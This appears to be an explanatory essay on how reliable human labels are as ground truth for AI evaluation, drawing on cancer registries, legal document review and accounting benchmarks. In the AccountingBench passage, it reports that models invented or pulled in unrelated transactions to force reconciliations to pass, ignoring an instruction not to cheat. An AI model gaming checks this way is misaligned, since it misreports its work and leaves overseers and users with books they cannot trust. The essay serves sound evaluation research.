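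Flatiron's Aaron Cohen told Borfitz (2025), in *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models*, that an evaluator who assumes the human is always right will miss the cases where the model was right and the human was wrong. Adding a second human doesn't identify those cases either, unless somebody goes back to the chart. Flatiron trains its human abstractors on the same guidelines, so two of them may make the same mistake, and a model that avoided it would then score lower than the human on that item.

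Flatiron Health (2025) used this design to test how well a system based on Anthropic's Claude could find when a patient's cancer had progressed, across 14 types of cancer. Flatiron counts progression only if a clinician treating the patient has confirmed it. The system's F1 scores were similar to those of the expert abstractors, and its data and theirs gave nearly identical estimates of how long patients lived without progression. Cohen, Krismer and Magee (2025), in *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events*, describe the result a little more cautiously, saying that performance "approached" that of experts.

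Borfitz reports that the system did less well on endometrial cancer, melanoma and a form of liver cancer. It had trouble distinguishing the tests that first established advanced disease from early signs of progression, and the charts were often unclear about this. Cohen said models and human abstractors tend to struggle with the same cases. If that is also true of heart patients, agreement between the abstractors on the hardest cardiac questions was probably well below 98%.

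*Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived ... Dataset* (Ward, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with human abstractors on prostate cancer records. Two Flatiron abstractors read the charts of 349 to 500 patients, depending on the variable. The model's F1 was about 2.1% lower than the abstractors' for the initial diagnosis, the metastatic diagnosis and the dates of both. It was 0.5% lower for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment. In one group of treated patients, median survival was 25.3 months in the model's data and 24.4 months in the human data. In another group, it was 15.8 months in the model's data and 15.9 months in the human data.

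Matching survival estimates are reassuring for researchers who study groups of patients, but they are weaker evidence about individual labels, because errors in opposite directions cancel out across a group. Palmér and colleagues compared the Swedish registry with medical records and found that the time from diagnosis to first recurrence differed by only 30 days on average. For individual women, however, the 95% limits of the difference ran from about 840 days in one direction to about 780 in the other.

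Matheson and colleagues could apply Flatiron's design to their own data by scoring the models against one abstractor's original answers. The two abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers, so this would change the models' overall accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The models therefore clearly disagreed with the abstractors more often than the abstractors disagreed with each other. The comparison could give a different result only on the hard questions.

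### What re-abstraction finds in each field

Outside re-abstraction shows how much reliability varies within a single registry. Brewster and colleagues randomly sampled 2,200 Scottish cancer registrations for 1990 and re-abstracted the 2,021 for which they found medical records. Shivshankar, Sarade and colleagues (2024), in *Quality assessment of a rural population-based cancer registry (PBCR) at Ratnagiri*, re-abstracted 101 cases from 2017 and 2018 in a mostly rural district of western India. The table gives the share of entries on which the registry and the second reader agreed.

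| Field | Scotland | Ratnagiri |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99.6% | 100% |
| Date of birth | 98.7% | 85.2% |
| Date of diagnosis or first treatment | 89% (within six weeks) | 85.3% |
| Tumor site, full code | 68% | 72.3% |
| Tumor site, ignoring the exact part of the organ | 94.6% | 89.1% |
| Tumor type (morphology code) | 85.5% | 92.1% |

Overall agreement at Ratnagiri was 91.1%, but that figure includes the patient's name and sex, on which the readers always agreed. A model that copied names correctly and guessed at tumor sites could get a fairly high overall score.

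Brewster and colleagues reported serious discrepancies in 2.8% of the Scottish cases. These were the 57 registrations that should not have been in the 1990 data. Fifteen of the patients, for example, had been diagnosed before 1989, and 11 did not live in Scotland. A wrong tumor site or morphology code did not count as serious by itself. An evaluator who asked a model for the morphology code would be grading it against answers with a discrepancy rate of 14.5%, about five times the rate of serious discrepancies. The morphology discrepancy rate rises to 28.3% if it includes codes that clerks seem to have inferred without a tissue or cell sample, such as from a chest X-ray.

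Many discrepancies are omissions rather than false statements. In 61% of the Scottish disagreements over tumor site, the registry had recorded the organ but not the part of it, which the second reader found in the chart. Clerks also overlooked details of tumor type, such as "mucin producing", that appeared in the body of a pathology report but not in its summary. A model that read the whole report and found the detail would be marked wrong if the grader required an exact match with the registry. Grading only the first three digits of the site code, which identify the organ, would avoid much of this problem but would not test whether the model can find the finer detail.

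One registry's error rates are a poor guide to another's. Site codes, compared at the level of the organ, were more reliable than morphology codes in Scotland but slightly less reliable at Ratnagiri, India. Date of birth was nearly perfect in Scotland but wrong or disputed in 15 of 101 cases at Ratnagiri. With only 101 cases, the Ratnagiri percentages could easily be off by several points, but not by enough to explain the difference in dates of birth.

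Agreement also varied by item in the Swedish re-abstraction of 747 women's records. The registry matched the second readers on the type of breast surgery in 95.8% of cases. The date of diagnosis matched exactly in only 16.3%, but was within 30 days in 76.6%. An evaluator who required the exact date would fail a model for differences that trained people routinely produce, so a 30-day allowance makes more sense unless the exact day matters.

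Regional recurrences, such as those in lymph nodes near the original tumor, are so rare that raw agreement is misleading. The registry matched the second readers on regional recurrence in 94.1% of women, but it included only 47% of the regional recurrences they found, and Cohen's kappa was 0.48. When Palmér and colleagues combined local, regional and distant recurrences into one category, the registry included 90% of them, so its staff usually knew that a cancer had come back but often misclassified where.

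### Whether the second reader is right

All these figures treat a difference between two readers as a possible error in the registry. A 1993 dispute over the Thames Cancer Registry in England concerned whether that is justified. Gulliford, Bell and colleagues (1993), in *The reliability of Cancer Registry records*, had compared the registry's entries for 466 bladder cancer patients with data a researcher independently extracted from their medical records. They judged the registry reliable except on tumor stage, which the medical records did not always document clearly.

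Pollock and Vickers (1993), in *Reliability of cancer registry records*, responded that they had checked the same registry's entries for colorectal cancer. They agreed with the registry on the exact date of diagnosis in 12% of cases, compared with 71% in the bladder study, and to within 30 days in 82%. The registry's rule was to use the first diagnosis from a tissue sample, then other diagnostic information, then clinical opinion, and finally death. Pollock and Vickers had applied this rule strictly and concluded that some clerks did not. They also objected to the bladder study's use of kappa, arguing that the registry was not an independent observer because it had taken its data from the case notes.

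In their *Reply to the letter from Drs Pollock and Vickers*, Gulliford and colleagues distinguished reliability, which is whether two readers of the same chart give the same answer, from validity, which is whether the answer is true. Their study had measured reliability. They thought Pollock and Vickers were wrong to treat the later reader as the standard, because an experienced registry clerk might well be more reliable than a less experienced researcher. They also suggested a medical reason for the difference in dates. Doctors nearly always diagnose bladder cancer at the first examination with a camera, while colorectal cancer is found in more varied ways.

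Gulliford and colleagues seem right about kappa, because two people can read the same notes independently as long as neither sees the other's answers. Pollock and Vickers have a stronger case on dates. Where the manual gives an explicit rule, the reader who follows it is right by the registry's definition, however experienced the other reader is. A model that followed the rule would also disagree with many of the clerks' entries. Questions that depend on judgment have no such rule, so an evaluator needs to know who the second reader was and what they had seen. In Scotland, one person reread all the charts and was not blind to the original entries, which may have made agreement look higher. Brewster and colleagues acknowledge that others might have interpreted the records differently.

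Zhong, Porto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, ran 22 openly available models on 2,416 reports of stroke procedures from three hospitals. They scored the models' answers against labels from trained hospital staff who had no formal clinical education. Llama 3.3 70B was the most accurate, at 94.8%. This figure is not comparable with the cardiac result because the researchers chose eight variables that the hospitals documented consistently and left out timings, the weakest category in the cardiac study. They also scored the other models only where Llama had given a valid answer, which favors Llama in the ranking.

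The disagreements between Llama and the staff are more informative. For each variable, the researchers drew 20 disagreements at random and had two senior stroke physicians and four medical students decide the correct answer. Each physician's vote was weighted 0.7 and each student's between 0.1 and 0.4, so the physicians prevailed whenever they agreed. Llama did better than the staff on seven of the eight variables.

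But some of the staff labels that looked wrong may have been correct. The staff could consult tables containing details missing from the written reports, while the panel judged from the reports, so a label taken from a table could have looked unsupported. The panel also did not review cases where Llama and the staff agreed, so it could not catch mistakes they shared.

Registry clerks can copy every diagnosis correctly and still produce labels that mean different things in different years, if doctors change how they classify a disease. *A plea for better coding rules for bladder cancer* (Schouten and Kiemeney, 1993) describes how doctors began to classify certain low-grade growths as noninvasive bladder cancer after 1973. This change appears to explain almost all of the increase in bladder cancer that the registry in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, recorded between 1975 and 1989.

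A chart can also be wrong. When a Scottish patient entered hospital in 1990, the admitting doctor noted a history of prostate cancer, and the registry recorded it. Brewster and colleagues made further inquiries and learned that another hospital had diagnosed bladder cancer in 1986. They found no evidence of prostate cancer. Two abstractors working from the admission note would have agreed on the wrong cancer, and a model that gave the same answer would have been marked correct.

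## What can lawyers' document reviews tell us about a model?

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. The side that receives a request searches its own files and hands over the documents that match. Lawyers have to decide whether each document matches the request, so a large case can produce more than a million labels. As with medical charts, the documents stay on file, and researchers can ask other lawyers to repeat the work. But a discovery request can be very vague, whereas registry abstractors have a manual. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) gives the example of a request for all documents that reflect discussions about unfair allocation of a product, or even the fear of it.

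### What lawyers and courts check

In a large case, junior lawyers on temporary contracts usually read the documents first. A senior lawyer who knows the case decides how broadly to interpret the request for documents, and the team rechecks samples of its work. Many teams also use technology-assisted review, in which software predicts which documents are responsive to it, often by learning from the lawyers' earlier decisions.

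The lawyer in charge of responding to a discovery request must certify that the response rests on a reasonable inquiry. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, describe a tension in the federal rules, which require courts to treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond but also to limit discovery that would cost more than it is worth. The rules do not require lawyers to read every document or find every responsive one.

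In June 2026, a federal magistrate judge in an antitrust case against LinkedIn held a generative AI tool to the same reasonableness and proportionality standards as any other review method, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). LinkedIn planned to let the tool, Relativity aiR, which is built on a large language model, make the final decision on 204,444 documents while people checked samples. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that the plaintiffs asked for error rates and an estimate of how many responsive documents the review missed. The judge refused because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn handed over.

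The plaintiffs could not measure how many relevant documents the review missed, because only LinkedIn had the documents it held back. A court's acceptance of a review therefore means only that nobody showed it to be unreasonable, and the label error rate could still be high.

### The Redgrave study

Also in June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of aiR with an older form of technology-assisted review. Keeling, who led the study, describes it in *Results Are In*, on the website of aiR's vendor. He and his colleagues took 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. To be responsive, a document had to contain evidence that someone had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal requirements on drug marketing and controlled substances. Merely mentioning opioid sales was not enough.

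In the older process, software ranked the documents and a team of 24 read them in roughly that order. The process selected a document only if a contract lawyer marked it responsive. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers did not know they were part of a study, so they had no reason to be more careful than usual. In the other process, a lawyer wrote instructions for aiR, which decided by itself whether each document was responsive.

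An expert on the subject read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and found 73 responsive. The table uses his answers as ground truth. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Older process | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Documents selected from the sample | 120 | 224 |
| Selected documents that the expert accepted | 47 | 64 |
| Recall | 64% | 88% |
| Precision | 39% | 29% |
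| Hours of human work on the whole collection | 1,123 | 18 |

The difference in recall is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They run from 52% to 75% for the older process and from 78% to 94% for aiR. Keeling argues that recall matters more than precision in many important cases, because a single missed document can change a lawyer's strategy. The older process scores higher on F1, which weights recall and precision equally, with 49% compared with 43% for aiR.

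### Scoring both tools on the same task

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzed Redgrave's data and concluded that the two recall figures are not comparable. In the older process, the software had to rank a document high enough for somebody to read it, and a contract lawyer then had to agree that it was responsive. In the other process, the only requirement was that aiR classify it as responsive.

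The older software missed very little. The contract lawyers stopped after reading 34,409 documents, and the expert's sample implies that these included about 71 of the 73 he judged responsive. The lawyers accepted 47 of the 71 and rejected 24, which accounts for all but about two of the 26 responsive documents that the older process missed.

The contract lawyers later coded the remaining 10,595 documents, so Cormack and Grossman could score both tools with and without the lawyers' approval.

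| Who makes the final decision | Recall of older process | Recall of aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers for the older process, aiR for its own (as published) | 64% | 88% |
| Contract lawyers for both | 64% | 59.5% |
| Software for both | 97.2% | 88% |

When both tools need the lawyers' approval, aiR finds three or four fewer of the expert's 73 documents than the older process does. That difference means little in such a small set.

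The 97.2% overstates how well the older software did, because it is calculated as if the software had selected every document that the lawyers read. Those documents make up 76% of the collection, and precision would be only about 9%. Cormack and Grossman concede that using the software this way would probably cost too much. A fairer test would have both tools select the same number of documents, which is possible because the older software produces a ranked list that can be cut off at any length. Cormack and Grossman did this and found that the remaining differences from aiR were within the margin of sampling error.

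They also tested a method of their own, which learned from 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions and did about as well as aiR. They have an interest in this result because they invented the family of methods it belongs to. At the contract lawyers' pace, 2,000 decisions would take roughly 50 to 65 hours, while aiR needed 18 hours of attorney time. Redgrave's comparison is still useful to a client choosing between the two complete processes, since the client will get the lawyers' mistakes along with the software. But it doesn't show that the language model is better than the older software at recognizing responsive documents.

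### A ceiling on recall

In the whole sample, the contract lawyers rejected 34% of the expert's 73 documents and accepted about 48. If every document needs the lawyers' approval, no tool can achieve a recall above about 66% (48/73) against the expert, even if it agrees with the expert about every document. The older process's 64% was close to that limit.

The lawyers also accepted many documents that the expert rejected. Of the roughly 124 documents the lawyers accepted, the expert also accepted 48, or 39%. The expert, the lawyers or both accepted about 73 + 124 − 48 = 149 documents, so the overlap is 48/149, or 0.32, about the same as for the invented lawyers A and B.

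The ceiling varies from one review to another. In an earlier study by Keeling and colleagues, first-pass reviewers screened 1,602 documents that software had already selected. Grossman and Cormack calculated from the published figures, in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* (2021), that an expert would have accepted 1,293 of these and that the reviewers rejected only 57 of those (4.4%). Screening raised precision from 80.7% to 89.3% and lowered recall from 75% to 71.7%. An evaluator can't assume either 4.4% or 34% for a new case, so an expert has to reread some of the documents that the first-pass reviewers rejected.

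The usual quality check cannot detect documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the older review process estimated its recall at 100% by sampling the documents it had set aside. The wrongly rejected documents also went back to the software as training examples, so it learned from the reviewers' mistakes.

Elusion, another common measure, is the share of responsive documents among those left behind. Keeling reports elusion of 3% for the older process and 1% for aiR. Elusion can be low even when a review misses many of the responsive documents. The older process's 3% represents 26 of the 880 documents left behind in the sample, when there were only 73 to find. Lawyers have overestimated their recall for decades. Roitblat and colleagues describe a 1985 study of about 40,000 documents from a case about a train that failed to stop. The legal teams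 thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%.

The contract lawyers' overlap of 0.32 with the expert is also a useful standard for judging the software. The 88% recall for aiR counts documents it labeled marginal and some it failed to process properly. If only its two most confident categories count, its overlap with the expert rises from 0.28 to 0.42, well above the contract lawyers' figure. This is better evidence for aiR than its recall, though Cormack and Grossman warn that such scores may depend on whether the person who wrote the instructions understood the request as the expert did.

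Cormack and Grossman's method had an overlap of 0.36 with the expert's decisions, slightly higher than that of the lawyers who trained it. This can happen if the lawyers' mistakes are partly random, because the software learns the pattern in their decisions and not each mistake. But an evaluator who used the lawyers' decisions as labels would mark the software wrong each time it corrected a lawyer's mistake.

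### Experts who disagree with themselves

After the expert finished his blind review, Redgrave showed him 151 documents that he had rejected but aiR had selected, along with aiR's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to responsive. Cameron adds that the expert moved six more to borderline, and calculates that the original review missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%.

The ten changes may not all be corrections. Nobody showed the expert an argument against the 73 documents he had accepted, and no second expert judged whether aiR's reasons were right or merely persuasive. Adding the ten documents to the ground truth would raise aiR's precision from 29% to 33% even if some of the changes were wrong. If an evaluator uses a model's arguments to challenge labels, someone who doesn't know which answer the model gave should review them, and the unchallenged labels need the same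 scrutiny.

Experts also change their minds without any help from software. Cormack and Grossman cite a state archivist who judged the same records at two different times. The overlap between his two sets of answers was 0.81 on whether a record fell under a legal hold, 0.64 on whether it was restricted and 0.60 on whether it was a public record. An overlap J corresponds to an F1 score of

F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

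If the archivist's first answers were the ground truth, his second answers would have F1 scores of 89%, 78% and 75%. A model that scored 80% on public records would match his first answers more closely than his second answers did, and a higher score might only mean that it had reproduced the decisions he made on a particular day.

### The same documents with different labels

Unlike Redgrave, whose reviewers labeled documents for a study, Roitblat and colleagues obtained labels from a real investigation. When Verizon was acquiring MCI, the Justice Department demanded documents about the deal. Over about four months, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers independently reread a random sample of 5,000 documents.

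The original lawyers had marked 488 of the 5,000 documents as responsive. Team A marked 1,209 and Team B marked 1,438, but they included only 238 and 263 of the original 488. Each team's overlap with the original review was about 16%, and their overlap with each other was 28%. Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator who co-wrote the study, then settled the 1,487 documents on which the teams disagreed, siding with Team A on 796 and Team B on 691. The adjudicated set contained 955 responsive documents, almost twice as many as the original.

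Roitblat and colleagues also had two commercial software systems classify the documents. The systems agreed with the original review on about 83% and 84% of documents, compared with 76% and 72% for the human teams. This comparison is not very informative, because software that marked nothing as responsive would have agreed on about 90%. The F1 scores, which are better evidence, were 34% and 38% for the systems and 28% and 27% for the teams.

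In their 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack rescored the two teams against the adjudicated labels. Team A's F1 rose from 28% to 68%, and Team B's from 27% to 67%, without either team changing an answer. Part of the rise is automatic, because the adjudicated labels consist of the teams' own answers, much as the consensus in the cardiac study consisted of the abstractors'. But changing the labels moved each team's score by 40 percentage points, while the systems had beaten the teams by 6 to 11. Grossman and Cormack reasonably considered the comparison between software and people inconclusive.

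### Carelessness or judgment

Having someone check the reviewers' labels can correct careless mistakes, but if reviewers disagree because the request has several reasonable interpretations, checking will only replace one interpretation with another.

The best evidence on this comes from the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search-technology evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2008 and 2009, the organizers invented lawsuits and document requests, and teams searched real documents for those responsive to the requests. Law students, professional reviewers and others judged whether a sample of the documents was responsive. Teams could appeal these judgments to a topic authority, a senior lawyer who had also told them how to interpret the request. Roitblat and colleagues report that the 2008 teams appealed 966 of 13,339 judgments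 and won about 80% of the appeals.

The 2009 documents were 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron. Grossman and Cormack compared two teams that used technology-assisted review with the first-pass reviewers on five requests, using the labels after appeals as ground truth. The technology-assisted teams averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, while the reviewers averaged 59% recall and 32% precision. The difference in recall was not statistically significant. The reviewers' recall ranged from 25% to 80% depending on the request.

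Grossman and Cormack examined 211 documents that professional reviewers had rejected but that both a technology-assisted team and the topic authority had accepted. They judged 65% of these rejections to be plain errors. In one case, a reviewer rejected an email saying "You owe $80 for fantasy football" when the request was for documents about fantasy football. Another 31% of the documents were responsive under the topic authority's instructions but not under every reasonable reading of the request. For example, the authority counted an automatic warning about a full mailbox as responsive to a request about the destruction of documents. The remaining 4% were truly debatable.

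The 4% probably understates how often a request is ambiguous. A document got into the group of 211 only if a team and the topic authority had both accepted it, so debatable documents were less likely to be included. Cormack had also worked on one of the two teams, and he and Grossman classified the errors themselves. Still, rejecting the email about fantasy football dues is hard to defend, and plain errors like that one would be worth correcting before using the reviewers' labels to score a model.

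TREC's topic authorities put more emphasis on judgment. In comments quoted by Roitblat and colleagues, they say lawyers interpret a request more broadly or narrowly depending on the opponent, the risk of handing over a document and their willingness to face a challenge. The same lawyer may change the interpretation during a case. These reasons do not appear in the documents, so a model that sees only the documents and the request will be marked wrong when its answers don't match the lawyer's strategy. Roitblat and colleagues reply, correctly, that software can learn a consistent strategy from examples, but the evaluator then has to provide examples from the same case, and they won't help if the strategy later changed.

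### When rankings survive disagreement

An evaluator who only wants to know which of several systems is best may not need very accurate labels. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested this on search systems, using three sets of judgments by different assessors on 49 topics. Any two sets overlapped by only 42% to 49%, and Voorhees inferred that a system could not be expected to do better than about 65% precision at 65% recall. But the systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever assessor's labels she used.

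This can happen because wrong labels often affect all the systems. If an assessor carelessly rejects a relevant document, every system that found it loses credit. Mistakes that hurt one system on one topic may help it on another, so they tend to cancel out over 49 topics. The TREC teams that averaged 77% recall and 85% precision exceeded Voorhees's supposed limit, but that limit applies to people who interpret a topic independently, and these teams had consulted the topic authority who also decided the appeals.

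Rankings are less reliable when the systems perform similarly. Researchers often compare two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) reviews studies that replaced human assessors with language models. One reported a tau of at least 0.8 between the rankings from human and machine labels, meaning that at least 90% of pairs were in the same order. In another, tau fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems, so about a quarter of the pairs were in the opposite order. These studies compare people with models, not with other people, but either kind of disagreement over labels easily hides small differences between good systems. An evaluator comparing the latest models usually has to detect such small differences.

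A ranking from a single case is also risky, because mistakes can't cancel out across topics. The Redgrave study had one request, one expert and one set of instructions for aiR. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best system finds enough documents for a lawyer to certify the response.

Rankings can fail completely if the labels come from one of the systems being compared. Suppose Redgrave had used the contract lawyers' decisions as ground truth instead of the expert's. The lawyers accepted about 124 documents in the sample, and the older process selected 120 of those. The older process would have had 97% recall and 100% precision, because its output was the lawyers' own decisions. aiR selected 224 documents, so its precision could not have exceeded about 55%, even if it had found everything the lawyers accepted.

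## Do audited accounts supply correct answers for accounting tasks?

An auditor's opinion is about total balances, which combine many accounting entries, whereas a lawyer's decision about one email doesn't affect the next. The tasks an evaluator might give a model are usually smaller, such as deciding which account an invoice belongs in or how much interest the company owes at the end of March. An opinion on the totals does not establish that either of these individual answers is correct.

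Audited books can contain errors that the auditor knows about. Auditors keep a list of the misstatements they find and ask the company to correct them. The company can leave some uncorrected and still receive a clean opinion, as long as those are immaterial both individually and together.

Other entries misstate a month without misstating the year. Suppose a company pays $12,000 in January to insure its office through December and records the whole amount as a January expense. The January books should instead show a $1,000 expense and an $11,000 asset for the unused insurance. The expense for the year is $12,000 either way, so an auditor of the annual statements has no reason to object. An evaluator who used the company's January entry as the label would mark a model wrong for correctly recording a $1,000 expense.

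### Bank balances, estimates and classifications

Labels are most reliable when somebody else holds the same record, as with wages on a tax return. A bank statement shows how much cash a company had on March 31, and the ledger must match it once the accountant adjusts for uncleared payments. An accountant can check loan balances and tax payments in much the same way.

An accounting estimate can have more than one acceptable answer. If customers owe a company $1 million, one accountant may expect 2% of it never to be paid and record a loss of $20,000, while another may expect 3% and record $30,000. Nobody will know who was closer until the customers pay or fail to pay, and an auditor might reasonably accept either figure. An evaluator should therefore accept a range of answers, not only the one recorded in the ledger.

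The correct account for a transaction can be uncertain even when the amount is known. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a test by Digits, an accounting software company, on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. None of the 19 general-purpose models classified more than 70% of them correctly. One difficulty was that purchases from the same merchant can belong in different accounts depending on how the business paid. An Uber ride charged to the corporate card may be ordinary travel, while one paid for another way may be part of the cost of serving a customer.

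*Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best general model scored 73% on a later version of the test. The researchers work for Digits and found that its own product did better, a result that a vendor has an interest in publishing. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. Outsourced accountants also did worse than the product. They may have been careless, but the labels may also have reflected each business's habits, which an outsider could not know.

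### A year of one company's books

In the summer of 2025, the company Penrose released AccountingBench, a benchmark in which models had to close the books of a real software company every month for a year. To close the books, an accountant records everything that belongs to the month and checks the ledger against outside records. In *Can LLMs Do Accounting?*, a developer who posts as yunyu listed the data sources as Stripe (customer payments), Ramp (company cards), Rippling (payroll) and Mercury (banking).

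Penrose compared the models' balances with those of one human CPA. The developers explained the set-up in an online discussion, copied on frontpage. They gave each model the company's list of accounts and eight months of earlier transactions to show how the company had treated similar items. The model could search the data and write its own programs. The developers cleared the model's working memory at the start of each month, but it could still look up its past decisions and comments.

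Public Accountant quotes Penrose as saying that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the CPA's after the first month. Later, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Some models could not close the books for even one month, according to Lee in *AI In Accounting*, an accounting firm's summary of the study. The developers ran each model three times and charted the run with the best final accuracy, so a typical run was probably worse than the chart suggests.

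Each month started from the balances that the model had left the month before, so an uncorrected mistake in February could still distort the books in December. The 15% is therefore not the share of entries that the models got wrong. One developer described a bank account whose opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. The models tended to do nothing about gaps like that, or to make only a superficial attempt to fix them. An evaluator could measure each month separately by starting it from the CPA's balances, but this would no longer test whether a model can keep a set of books in order from month to month.

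Penrose also required each model to reconcile its ledger with the outside records. When the balances did not match, some models invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones to make up the difference, according to passages of Penrose's page quoted on frontpage. One agent wrote in its log, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." Claude and Grok kept trying until they got past the check, although the prompt included an explicit instruction not to cheat.

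These books would have passed a test that checked only whether the balances matched. An evaluator needs the CPA's entries, or someone to review the model's entries, to tell a real reconciliation from one that was forced to match.

Penrose wrote that a human accountant would never behave like this. Several people in the discussion disagreed, saying that bookkeepers often post an entry, called a plug, just to make the books balance. Anonymous comments are poor evidence of how common plugs are, but any archive of real books may contain some. A plug makes a very bad label because no document supports it, so a model could match it only by inventing the same entry.

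One disputed label concerned a payment to Vercel, a web-hosting service. Claude recorded it as a software subscription, while Penrose counted it as cost of goods sold. The choice changes the company's gross profit but not its net profit. A commenter objected that an accountant who had never heard of Vercel would ask the client. A developer replied that the ledger contained earlier examples for the model to follow. Those examples make the label fairer, but the item then tests whether the model follows this company's past practice, so a model that repeated the company's habitual mistakes would get full marks.

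Penrose tested models that are now well over a year old, such as Claude 4 and Grok 4, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Tasks set in invented companies

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) used invented books instead of real ones in *APEX-Accounting*, a benchmark they built for Mercor, which hires experts to create tests and training data for AI, and Ramp, which sells finance software. For the version released in July 2026, 42 accounting experts wrote 160 tasks about 10 fictional companies, each closing its books at the end of a month. The announcement, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), says that accountants wrote every transaction. The paper says more specifically that most files were filled in synthetically, following the experts' specifications and with their review.

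A model receives a short request and has to find the relevant files, usually about seven, by itself. In some tasks it must reconcile two sets of records or post transactions, and in others explain changes from the budget or calculate expenses the company owes but has not yet paid. Another AI model grades the response against about 14 yes-or-no criteria per task.

In one of the sample tasks, a law firm needs to check the costs it has paid on behalf of clients. Its list of these costs and its general ledger both show a balance of zero, but the firm has recorded $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when it should have recorded them as an asset. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, reported that the balances matched and that no dollar adjustment was needed. It had not opened the document that authorized the firm to recover the fees. The model met 11 of the 24 criteria.

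The law firm example shows the main advantage of inventing a company. Benchek and colleagues know about the $23,500 because the experts planted it. If a real firm had made this mistake and its accountant had also stopped at the matching zeros, the archive would contain the same wrong answer Muse Spark gave, and the model would have scored well.

Claude Fable 5 had the best score in the original test, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average, but it fully solved only 9.5% of tasks on a single attempt. No model fully solved more than 2.6% of tasks on all eight attempts. For 93 of the 160 tasks, none of the nine models ever produced a complete solution.

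Scores have since risen. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, with margins of error of nearly five points. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the test now has 100 tasks, averages four runs instead of three and penalizes responses that hedge by offering several answers. The models have almost certainly improved, but the changes to the test could account for some of the 15-point difference. Mercor says even the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

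### What the experts agreed on

Benchek and colleagues report that three experts, judging whether 120 model responses met their criteria, agreed with one another 92.8% of the time. Each expert made 1,687 judgments, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among three or more raters, was 0.857. These figures measure how consistently the experts applied the criteria, not whether accountants agree on the answers. A grader who has been told that the correct figure is $23,500 only needs to check whether the response contains it, so two graders can agree perfectly even if that figure is wrong.

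In a smaller but more direct check of the labels, accountants who had never seen the tasks solved 20 of them from scratch, using only the request and the company's files. Their answers matched the official ones on 19 tasks. On the remaining task, they differed on 3 of 19 criteria. Those 3 are 1.1% of the 276 criteria in the whole check. This is encouraging, but with only 20 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks with a mismatch runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

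The agreement also results partly from how the experts chose the tasks. They aimed for tasks with a single defensible answer that a model could reach from the files alone. They removed 24 tasks in which the model was supposed to refuse or ask for clarification, although Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that staff accountants constantly have to judge when to ask a question. The benchmark may therefore have a much lower label error rate than a real ledger, but mainly because the experts left out the questions on which accountants would disagree or need to call someone.

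Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the companies on which three leading models scored lowest. This selection could have raised the share of wrong labels, because a capable model tends to score low when the label is wrong as well as when the task is hard. The 20-task check is somewhat reassuring because it came after this selection. Experts also reviewed low-scoring responses by hand to confirm that the model had made a mistake. In one confirmed case, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted donations because it mistook a program director's report for the donor's written permission.

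Other developers have combined real and invented material. *Finch* uses spreadsheets and emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and from other financial institutions. These files did not come with labels, and turning them into 172 workflows took more than 700 hours of expert work. *AuditBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pairs the published financial statements of large US companies with invented transactions and tests whether models can find inconsistencies. The models had trouble explaining the errors they detected and citing the relevant accounting standards. A test like this probably has to use invented transactions, because listed companies don't publish their ledgers.

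### What audit inspections reveal

An evaluator who has real audited books will want to know how often auditors are wrong. The closest official US figures are the PCAOB's rates of deficient audits, in which the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence. Ho and Flook also report the rates for individual firms, which vary widely.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
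| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

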